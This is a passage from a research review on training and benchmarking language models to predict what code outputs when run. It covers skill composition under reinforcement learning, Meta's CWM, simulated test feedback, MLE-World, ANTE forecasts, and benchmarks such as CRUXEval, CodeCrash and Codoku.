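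Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used output prediction for a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 Python functions that change a piece of text, for example by removing repeated letters or adding the text's mirror image. They gave the functions meaningless names such as `func_16`, so a model could not guess from the name what a function did.

In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given each function's code and predicted outputs. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model on these examples, so it had to learn what each named function does. In the second stage, the prompts included only the functions' names, sometimes with one function applied to another's output. For example, if the first function removes repeated letters and the second appends the reversed string, "tihess" becomes "tihes" and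 then "tihessehit".

The researchers divided the functions into two groups, and used combinations from one group for training and from the other for testing. The model had learned each test function separately but never practised combining them. These are the results in percent, where imitation means training on the model's own correct answers:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
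|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Imitation on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions also raised accuracy on problems that nest four, from 1% to about 15%. Both the two-function problems and reinforcement learning were necessary, since neither training on single functions nor training by imitation came close to that accuracy.

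The models also made different kinds of errors. On problems with three functions, the model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs never ignored the nesting, while the other models did so in more than half of their answers. Its mistakes mostly came from applying an individual function wrongly. With five nested functions, a model trained on a mix of single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it had for Absolute Zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities partly because they tested problems the original model could already solve.

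The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. All the reinforcement learning used text functions. A model that had first learned basic Countdown by imitation solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to about 20%, and training on both single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had learned to combine functions but had never practised Countdown failed completely.

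This is the best evidence that output prediction can teach something that transfers, because the comparison with single functions rules out many general effects of reinforcement learning as explanations. But the experiment used only one model in a small, artificial setting. The first stage may also have created part of the problem being studied, since a model trained on some 116,000 examples with a single function could have learned to expect only one. Practice on pairs may then have restored an ability that Llama had before. Testing the original model on nested functions with their code shown would help to settle this.

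Other studies agree that models need practice at combining skills, but disagree about how much reinforcement learning can do alone. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematical skills separately and found that they rarely solved problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks helps with the individual skills, but that practice on individual skills does not reliably help with combined tasks.

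*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. Its problems are chains in which the model evaluates or inverts functions, much like output and input prediction. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already been trained to imitate some two-part examples, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could already do the individual steps. One possible reason is that the model almost never solved such long chains and so received almost no rewards to learn from, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two.

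Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found limits even within Countdown. Their models learned to solve larger puzzles and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, but had lasting trouble with some deeply nested ones. A problem's difficulty therefore depends on its structure as well as its number of steps.

Yuan and colleagues think Guru's models may have improved at mathematics after training on other subjects because they already knew the basic steps and learned to combine them. The random-reward experiments suggest a different explanation, that almost any training brings out what a model already knows. Comparing training on one-step and multi-step code-prediction tasks, using the same format and amount of training, would help distinguish these explanations. If the gains come from learning to combine steps, the multi-step tasks should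 help much more with mathematics.

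## Why learn to predict what an interpreter can compute?

If a model needs to know what a program returns, it seems simpler to let it run the program. An interpreter runs a short Python function in a fraction of a second and gives the exact answer, while a language model needs far more computation to predict that answer and still makes mistakes. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team introduced Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on a large collection of execution traces. On CRUXEval-O, CWM averages 1,164 tokens of reasoning per problem and gets 94.3% right.

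Researchers give two main reasons for training models to predict the result of running code. Running code can be slow, unsafe or impossible, and a model that can predict what code will do might write better code.

### When running the code is the hard part

Maimon and colleagues give several reasons to predict what code will do instead of running it. Real projects need the right libraries and settings, unfinished code may not run at all, unfamiliar code needs a sandbox, and execution can take a long time. A run of MLE-bench, which tests how well AI agents build machine-learning models, can last nine hours. Meta's team had to set up real projects before it could collect execution traces from them. It used an AI agent and the projects' own automated build instructions to prepare more than 35,000 working copies.

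Running a program also can't always answer questions such as whether it will ever stop. Meta's team tested whether models could predict this for 230 short programs, half of which never stop. With reasoning, CWM judged about 94% correctly. But Qwen3-32B did equally well without Meta's trace training, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on that training. The team also hopes to build a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead to a later line or find an input that leads to a chosen state. Finding such inputs would extend input prediction to the middle of a program.

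Simulating a program line by line is a poor way to save time, however, so prediction helps with slow programs only if the model can skip most of the steps. CWM's traces of CRUXEval functions use about 23 tokens per step. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 230,000 tokens, which is over the model's limit of 131,000, while Python would finish it in milliseconds. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gave CWM up to 8,000 tokens per trace, and the model reached that limit on 4.1% of HumanEval runs, even though most of the functions are short.

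Training a model to predict results also requires running many programs first. The training is worthwhile only if the model makes enough useful predictions about programs that nobody has run.

### Does learning to predict improve code writing?

CWM is named after world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. In its traces, each action is a line of Python and the environment is the set of local variables. Meta's team traced more than 120 million functions and collected three million records of AI agents fixing bugs and adding missing code in software projects. These records include the computer's response to each command.

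To measure what each kind of data contributes, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of general data, then continued for another trillion tokens with different data mixtures. It tested the resulting models on CRUXEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model solves an issue if its changes to the code pass hidden tests.

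| Data added to the mixture | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but changed the SWE-bench Verified score by the equivalent of only one issue in 500. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test prediction separately from coding agents' performance.

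The result is strong evidence against a large benefit for practical work, but it can't rule out a small one. With 500 issues and a solve rate near 18%, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The models also weren't trained with reinforcement learning, which might have taught them to use what they learned from the traces. The team didn't test agent records without traces, so traces and agent records might work better together.

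The lack of transfer makes sense because the test requires an agent to fix an issue by finding the relevant files, deciding what to change and editing them. The agent can run the code to see what happens, so being able to predict the result doesn't help it much.

Maimon and colleagues found much the same with shorter programs. They had a language model rewrite execution traces as ordinary prose, which can skip the dull parts of a run. In one example, a function finds the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The explanation works through two rounds of the loop and then describes the rest together. (It also wrongly says that a running value grows by 1 each time, but the final answer is right, so it passed the researchers' filter.)

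Adding these explanations to supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 75.5% on CRUXEval-O, and the 3-billion-parameter version from 37.5% to 68.0%. The larger model's code-writing scores hardly changed, going from 63.4% to 63.2% on MBPP, from 65.2% to 65.9% on an extended version of HumanEval, and from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench. In both studies, a model became much better at predicting execution without becoming better at writing code. To get a practical benefit, Maimon and colleagues had the model use its predictions explicitly.

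### Testing programs by simulating them

After the supervised stage, they trained models by reinforcement learning on their roughly 143,000 output-prediction examples from programming contests. This raised CWM's accuracy from 30.3% to 89.6% on one set of contest programs and from 38.4% to 89.2% on another.

The simplest use of this skill is to choose among several solutions. Contest problems usually come with between one and four public tests, each giving an input and the expected output. The model writes k solutions, predicts what each would print on each test input, and submits

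the solution s that maximises the number of tests t where predicted output(s, input_t) = expected output_t.

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list, and the public tests are [3, 4, 6] giving 10 and [5] giving 0. A solution that adds up every number would print 13 and 5. If the model predicts these outputs correctly, it will reject that solution in favour of one that passes. It breaks ties between solutions at random.

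Choosing this way raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points, according to the results section (the introduction gives a maximum of 5.5). It helps because models often submit programs that fail the public tests, even though those tests are in the question. On one set of problems, Qwen3-32B's first attempt passed the public tests 56.3% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts passed them 79.0% of the time.

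One model can write the solutions and another can predict their outputs. A version of CWM trained only to predict outputs was right 86.1% of the time on programs written by Qwen3-32B, and using its predictions to choose among those programs worked almost as well as running the tests.

The other use is repairing programs. The model writes a program, then predicts its output on the public tests from the program and the test input alone, so it can't copy the expected output. It then compares its prediction with the expected output and either submits the program or rewrites it.

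In one example, the task is to decide whether typing one given string, but pressing backspace in place of some of its letters, can produce another given string. The model's first program didn't allow for pressing backspace when there was nothing to delete. The model predicted that this program would print NO for every case, although two answers should have been YES. It found the mistake, removed the faulty condition, predicted the right output for the new program and submitted that program.

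These are the shares of problems solved with one submission on sets of 282 and 287 problems, in percent:

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Trained to solve contest problems | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained to solve, predict and repair, with simulated feedback | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| The same model with real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulated feedback improved results about half as much as real execution did. The gain over ordinary training was modest, partly because learning several tasks at once seems to lower the accuracy of first attempts. On CodeContests, the repair model's first programs were right 57.8% of the time, 3 percentage points less than those of the model trained only to solve problems. Repair then fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%.

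Training on several tasks also made predictions less accurate. When CWM learned to solve problems and predict outputs together, it correctly predicted 80.2% of the outputs of its own programs on CodeContests, compared with 85.0% when it learned only to predict outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 68.4% and 74.6%.

Models without this training did worse when they used the repair procedure. Qwen3-32B fell from 44.7% to 34.1% on CodeContests and from 58.6% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench. The released version of CWM fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points, although its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts rose very slightly. Maimon and colleagues observed that the models often predicted outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback.

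Even the trained models have trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms. Predicting a program's output on a small test also doesn't show whether the program is fast enough for a large one. On CodeContests, 82.5% of the repaired programs passed the public tests but only 63.2% passed the private ones, which cover unusual cases and time limits.

These experiments don't really resolve the original objection, because contest programs are easy to run. Real execution gave better results and would take far less compute. To evaluate the method for choosing among solutions, the researchers used 20 solutions per problem and five predictions per test, or up to 400 simulations for a single problem. The case for prediction depends on whether it also works when programs are hard to run.

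### Predicting slow experiments

Machine-learning experiments are a good place to test this because each run may train a model for hours. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of 497,056 such runs, more than half of which had crashed. The model reads a program, a description of the data, the installed packages and the time limit. Without simulating the program step by step, it predicts the type of any error, the text the program would print, and its score on validation data (data kept out of training to measure quality).

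On 1,700 new programs, its predicted text matched the real output 77.9% of the time, as judged by another language model. The best of the much larger models prompted for the same task reached 41.1%. Copying the result of the most similar program in the logs gave 28.0%, so the model had learned to do more than look up old runs. However, the new programs covered the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three unfamiliar tasks, accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model.

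Ko and colleagues then used the predictions to guide an AI agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent considers four candidate programs and runs at most one. They tried five ways to use the predictions, such as picking the program with the best predicted score or revising a program after a predicted error. They measured each version of the agent by its average percentile on the leaderboards of past competitions, over 51 trials of 12 hours each.

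The agent reached an average percentile of 45.4 without predictions and between 47.1 and 52.1 with them, across the five methods. Ko and colleagues then let the agent skip the real run when the model was confident in its prediction, except when a candidate had the best predicted score so far. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%. The best result was a percentile of 55.4 with 5.7 hours of execution, compared with 9.9 hours for the original agent.

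The time saved is clearer than the gain in quality. Skipping runs changed the best method's percentile by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4. The comparison also favours the guided agents, because their prediction model had learned from almost half a million runs on the same tasks, and the original agent had no access to those runs. A better test of the predictions started from 150 fixed points in the search and compared each method with and without the predicted text. All three methods did better with it. The largest improvement, from 14.0 to 20.6, was for a method that combines ideas from several candidates into a new program.

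Timeouts were the hardest outcome to predict, and they waste the most time. Run time is hard to predict for ordinary software too. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked models to predict test results, errors, memory use and run time for code from SWE-bench Verified. Even frontier models did only modestly well.

### Forecasts inside a coding agent

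*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction alongside execution. Before each action, its coding agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether the action's test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also marks the forecast as "trust" or "abstain". The agent then takes the action, and the result shows whether the forecast was right.

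The agent first learns this format by imitation, from examples labelled with the actual outcomes. Reinforcement learning then trains it to forecast the results of its own actions and to judge which forecasts to trust. A correct trusted forecast earns α, a wrong one costs γ, and abstaining costs a fixed amount. If the forecast is right with probability p, the expected reward for trusting it is

p × α − (1 − p) × γ,

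which is positive only when p is greater than γ / (α + γ). For example, if α is 1 and γ is 3, the agent needs to be right more than 75% of the time.

These rewards also help identify which steps in a long attempt were useful. For each step, the system adds up the forecast rewards from that step onwards and compares the total with the average for steps with the same forecast in other attempts at the same task. Steps with above-average totals get extra credit, on top of the reward for solving the task.

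These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, in percent:

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without forecasts | 23.4 | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| Imitation with forecasts | 24.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without forecasts | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with forecasts, no step credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| Full *ANTE* | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

Writing forecasts made little difference after imitation alone, but at 32B, the full method finished 6.2 points ahead of the matched agent without forecasts, with about half of that lead coming from step credit. The share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during the same training. The 32B model's scores varied by about a point across repeated tests, so the lead is probably real for that model, but the researchers don't report repeated training runs.

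The agent also used the forecasts to choose actions. When it abstained or expected a failure, it wrote three alternatives and ran the one with the best forecast. This added 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points at the three model sizes. At 7B, this method used 31% more tokens than a single attempt, whereas four full attempts used more than four times as many.

Ge and colleagues also report broad transfer. Their 32B agent with forecasts beat the one without by 1.8 points on CRUXEval-O, 6.6 on CRUXEval-I and an average of 6.2 across 11 reasoning tests. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 80.0% compared with 63.3%, a difference of five problems out of 30. But part of this apparent transfer could come from the agent without forecasts losing ability during training. Both agents started from Qwen3-32B, which scored 72.9% on the same AIME and 97.2% on MATH-500 in Meta's comparison of models. The agent without forecasts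 scored lower than that on both, with 94.8% on MATH-500, while the agent with forecasts matched Qwen3-32B's 97.2%. The test settings may have differed, however.

### Do the predictions have to be right?

An agent may not benefit from access to accurate predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can process images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. For games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models did worse on average when they had access to it, but the GPT-5 family was the exception. Some models almost never used the simulator, and others misread or ignored its results.

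Agents can also improve after learning predictions that are wrong. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what would happen next in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One version earned rewards for matching the true next observation, and another for matching an observation taken from a different point in the training data. A third earned rewards by coin flip. They then tested how well each version predicted the game and how well it played:

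| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved, one attempt | Tasks solved, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting but kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. Training with coin flips kept 73%, similar to the effect of random rewards on mathematics in *Spurious Rewards*. When the prompt didn't list the available actions, the model trained on true observations solved fewer tasks than either of the other two models.

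Much of the improvement seems to have come from more basic changes in behaviour. Before training, 63% of the model's steps failed to produce a valid action, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating itself. All three kinds of training cut the failures to below 20% and the repetition to below 4%.

ALFWorld is very different from programming, and the untrained model was weak enough that almost any training might have helped, but the experiment is still a good reason for caution about *ANTE*. Comparing *ANTE* with its baseline shows that adding forecasts and their rewards helped. However, no version learned from mismatched outcomes, so *ANTE*'s lead may not depend entirely on accurate forecasts. Evidence that accuracy matters is stronger for systems that act directly on their predictions. In Maimon and colleagues' repair experiments, replacing predicted outputs with real ones raised the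 same model's score by 2.1 points on CodeContests and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench.

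## How well do current models do, and where do they fail?

As of late 2026, the best reasoning models almost always predict the output of a short program correctly. They make more mistakes on programs that run longer, and scores are much lower on the latest tests of complex code from real projects.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, gives the most recent detailed measurements, based on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the cases use solutions to hard programming-contest problems, 30 use textbook algorithms, and 30 use different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The typical contest solution scores 16 on a standard measure of branching, compared with 3 for the even-number function. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

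Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, one after a short run and one after a longer run of the same program on a different input. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, either partway through a loop or just after it. In one case, the program loops over a string of 0s and 1s. The short input has five characters and gives an output of 9, while the long one repeats "01" 501 times and gives 251,502.

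These are the scores in percent, counting missing replies as wrong:

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
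| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes the largest difference, adding 33 to 55 points to a model's overall score. The study did not include the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which probably do better.

Models clearly make more mistakes when programs run longer. On the Python programs, answers from the four models with full reasoning were right for the short input and wrong for the long one in 339 cases, and the reverse in only 26. But a longer input can also change which branches run, how large the numbers get and how long the answer is, so the length of the run may not explain all the extra mistakes. Among questions of the same kind, the odds of a mistake rose by about 5% with each doubling in the length of the run, and the margin of error included no effect.

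A model may also find a shortcut. In the example above, the program's total after k copies of "01" is k × (k + 1), so a model that finds this formula can compute 501 × 502 = 251,502 without going through the loop 1,002 times. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a checked fact of this kind for 12 difficult programs. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the fact and 24 without it. In a second version of the test, it got 24 right both with and without the fact.

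Questions about variables are harder partly because the model has to get every requested value right. In the example, the variables after the loop include the final answer and two other numbers. The model also has to read a modified program and give its answer as structured data, so the lower scores don't prove that models lose track of variables partway through a run.

The NetworkX routine was too hard to be informative. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of its 120 questions correctly, and no other setting answered any.

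A 77% average on long tasks could mean that a model solves most of them some of the time, which would make them good training material for reinforcement learning. It could also mean that the model always solves about three quarters of them and never solves the rest, in which case it would learn nothing from either group. The study collected only one answer per question, so its results don't show which is the case.

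### Is CRUXEval saturated?

CRUXEval-O has been close to saturated for reasoning models since early 2025. *CodeCrash* (April 2025) reported scores of 98.1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 95.4% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that scores 98.1% misses only 15 of the 800 questions, which leaves little room to measure improvement in newer models.

Short input prediction questions also seem to be nearly solved, though the evidence is less complete than for output prediction. Gemini 2.0 Flash with chain of thought had the best CRUXEval-I score in *CodeCrash*, 84.9%, but *CodeCrash* did not test reasoning models on input prediction. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) made new input and output questions from problems on two coding websites. In October 2025, o4-mini scored 98.1% on these questions and GPT-5 scored 97.8%, while the older GPT-4o scored 57.7%.

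CRUXEval is still useful for testing small models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested models on 200 of its output prediction questions, with no reasoning before the answer. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B got 40.0% right, and a DeepSeek-Coder model of about 7 billion parameters got 45.5%.

Code World Model has particular trouble with string outputs when it has to write out every step. Rahmani measured a score of 85.0% on CRUXEval-O using execution traces, compared with the 94.3% that Meta reported with ordinary reasoning. Excluding traces that ran out of space, strings accounted for 73% of the wrong answers but only 46% of the outputs.

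Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent that can run programs can find the answer with a few tool calls, without understanding the program. Such an agent's score is therefore very weak evidence that it understands code.

These short functions now have little to teach a strong model through reinforcement learning, because most groups of rollouts would contain only right answers.

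### Code from real projects

CRUXEval functions use no outside libraries and rarely call other functions. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, from December 2025, compared such functions with methods from popular Python projects. It rated each problem on nine measures, including branching, nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables, and classed a problem as simpler or more complex if at least six measures agreed. No problem from the earlier tests was classed as more complex.

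Real methods often take objects instead of plain numbers and strings. For example, one method from Django, a tool for building websites, takes an object representing a web form field. The object has five true-or-false settings and contains a second object with two text values. The researchers wrote such objects as structured text and gave the model a copy with the values removed, so it only had to fill in the blanks. They checked a predicted input by running the method on it.

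The test used 250 simpler and 250 more complex problems. These are some of the scores in percent:

| Model | Inputs, simpler | Inputs, complex | Outputs, simpler | Outputs, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.4 | 34.0 | 78.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0 | 31.6 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6 | 30.8 | 73.6 | 37.2 |
| Average of ten settings | 65.6 | 28.2 | 72.3 | 36.1 |

Many incorrect input predictions were nearly right. On complex code, the models predicted 60.8% of the values in an input correctly on average, but got every value right in only 28.2% of cases. For outputs, the two figures were much closer, at 40.2% and 36.1%.

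Part of the difficulty was knowing what form the answer should take. Without the blank copy of the object, the average score on output prediction for the five models with full reasoning fell from 39.0% to 23.6% on complex code. On simpler code, it fell only from 74.5% to 72.2%.

Other mistakes concerned the program itself. One function returns "nan", short for "not a number", if either of its arguments is "nan". Gemini 3 Pro treated "nan" as an ordinary finite number, skipped the branch that handles it and predicted that the function would return nothing. An early version of Code World Model followed another function correctly but answered with the number 0 instead of the string "0".

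These results are a year old, and two of the three models in the table are small models within their families. The results show that in 2025, models with high CRUXEval scores scored lower on complex code, but they don't show how much the newest models have narrowed that gap.

In *CodeSense* (June 2025), Roy, Chen and colleagues found even lower scores. They ran 744 Python, C and Java projects, recorded their execution, and asked 14 models about whole functions, short blocks and single statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall but predicted only about 12% of inputs correctly, even for small functions.

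That figure understates its ability, because Roy and colleagues accepted only the stored input, even when other inputs also worked. The results for predicting outputs don't have this problem, so they are more informative. No model got more than half of the single Python statements right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 20% right on blocks of three statements.

Models struggled most with arithmetic and calls to library functions. Adding the definitions of the library functions to the prompt made no significant difference. The results of some calls may have been impossible to predict, since a function in Python's `os` module can depend on files or settings that the question doesn't include. *CodeSense* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models do at the end of 2026.

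### False comments and misleading names

A model can also go wrong by trusting the words in a program more than its instructions. *CodeCrash* tested this with 1,279 output questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The researchers altered the programs in ways that left their outputs unchanged, and 17 models without built-in reasoning answered directly. These are the average losses:

| Change to the program | Loss in percentage points |
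|---|---|
| New names, rewritten conditions and code that never runs | 14.0 |
| False comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading `print` lines | 13.3 |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 11.1 |

For the even-number function, a false hint might be a comment that the loop adds every number and returns 13.

Chain of thought reduced the harm from misleading hints, but they could still lower a reasoning model's accuracy. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini fell from 98.1% to 85.0% on CRUXEval and from 100% to 71.6% on the LiveCodeBench questions. It lost less with low effort. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.3 and 0.6 points on the same sets. The hints also made QwQ-32B write far more, and its output exceeded 32,000 tokens on four questions. On one of these, it reached the right output early but kept re-examining it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

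False comments slightly raised the average score on input prediction. The researchers explain that a comment can lead a model to choose an easy input for which part of the program doesn't run.

By October 2025, the best models had largely overcome this problem. When Gao and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to their own questions, GPT-5's average score did not change, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0% of its score, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.8%. Other models were still vulnerable, including Qwen3-235B, which lost 27.6% of its score when the code contained false comments.

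### Answering for the wrong program

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made small changes that do affect the output, such as replacing a plus with a minus or changing a single number. If `n % 2 == 0` becomes `n % 2 == 1`, the function that adds the even numbers in a list adds the odd numbers instead, and [3, 4, 6] gives 3. A model that recognises the familiar function but misses the change will still answer 10, an error that Yang and colleagues call reversion.

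They started with common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and kept only altered versions that ran without errors, gave a different output and used much the same lines as the original. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Original correct | Altered version correct | Answered for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 |
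| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

A second set of programs supports the explanation that the older models relied on familiarity. These programs were random combinations of list operations that no model was likely to have seen. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 45.8% of them right before the changes and 45.5% after, so altering a program barely affected its accuracy when there was no familiar answer to give.

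Familiarity still had some influence on the reasoning models. When Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions of a common function and asked which one it was more confident about, it picked the original 97% of the time, although it could predict both almost perfectly. With the random programs, it picked each version about half the time.

The reasoning models in the April 2025 study already made few of these mistakes, so small changes to familiar programs are now more useful for training and testing weaker models than for challenging strong ones.

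### Making tasks harder while keeping the check

The simplest way to make a task harder is to lengthen the run, since the executor can still produce the answer in a fraction of a second. But this can turn the task into bookkeeping, because even rare errors add up. A model that handles each round of a loop correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 1,000 rounds without a mistake only 37% of the time, even if it understood the program perfectly. Large numbers similarly turn the task into a test of arithmetic, which CRUXEval was designed to avoid.

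Chaining different functions lengthens a task without just repeating the same step. *Playing Psychic* (2026) does this with CRUXEval by passing the output of one function to a second and then a third. The executor can check a chain as easily as a single function. These chains also resemble the nested text functions that gave the best evidence of transfer.

It is still uncertain whether branching alone makes programs harder for models, although nesting and branching should demand more reasoning than extra rounds of the same loop. In the December 2025 study, models struggled most with nested loops and nested conditions, and their scores fell as branching increased. The October 2026 study found no consistent link between branching and mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier study compared short textbook-style functions with real project code, which differs in many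 other ways, while the later one compared programs within the same group.

Objects and calls between functions make tasks more realistic, but the prompt should show the code of the functions that the program calls and the form of the expected answer. Otherwise, the model may fail because it doesn't know how a library works or how to write down an object. For large objects, a reward for each correct value would distinguish a nearly correct answer from a completely wrong one. This works only for outputs, because an input that differs from the stored one may still be right.

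Hiding part of the program can make a task hard even for an agent that can run code. In *Codoku*, the model gets a Python function with some variable names, numbers and operators missing. It has to fill the gaps so that the function returns a given output on a given input, follows a given path through the code and uses only the listed numbers. Even a toy puzzle with eight gaps has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six work. To generate each puzzle, a program builds a complete function and then removes parts of it, so there is always at least one solution. The checker accepts any filling that meets the conditions.

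Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted 300 of these puzzles in September 2026. They could use any tools, including the checker, and had up to an hour and $15 for each puzzle. They solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best model solved 54% of the large ones. As in input prediction, the model must search for something that makes the program produce a known result, but strong models have much more room to improve on these puzzles. However, the functions are artificial, and nobody has yet shown that training on them helps with ordinary code.
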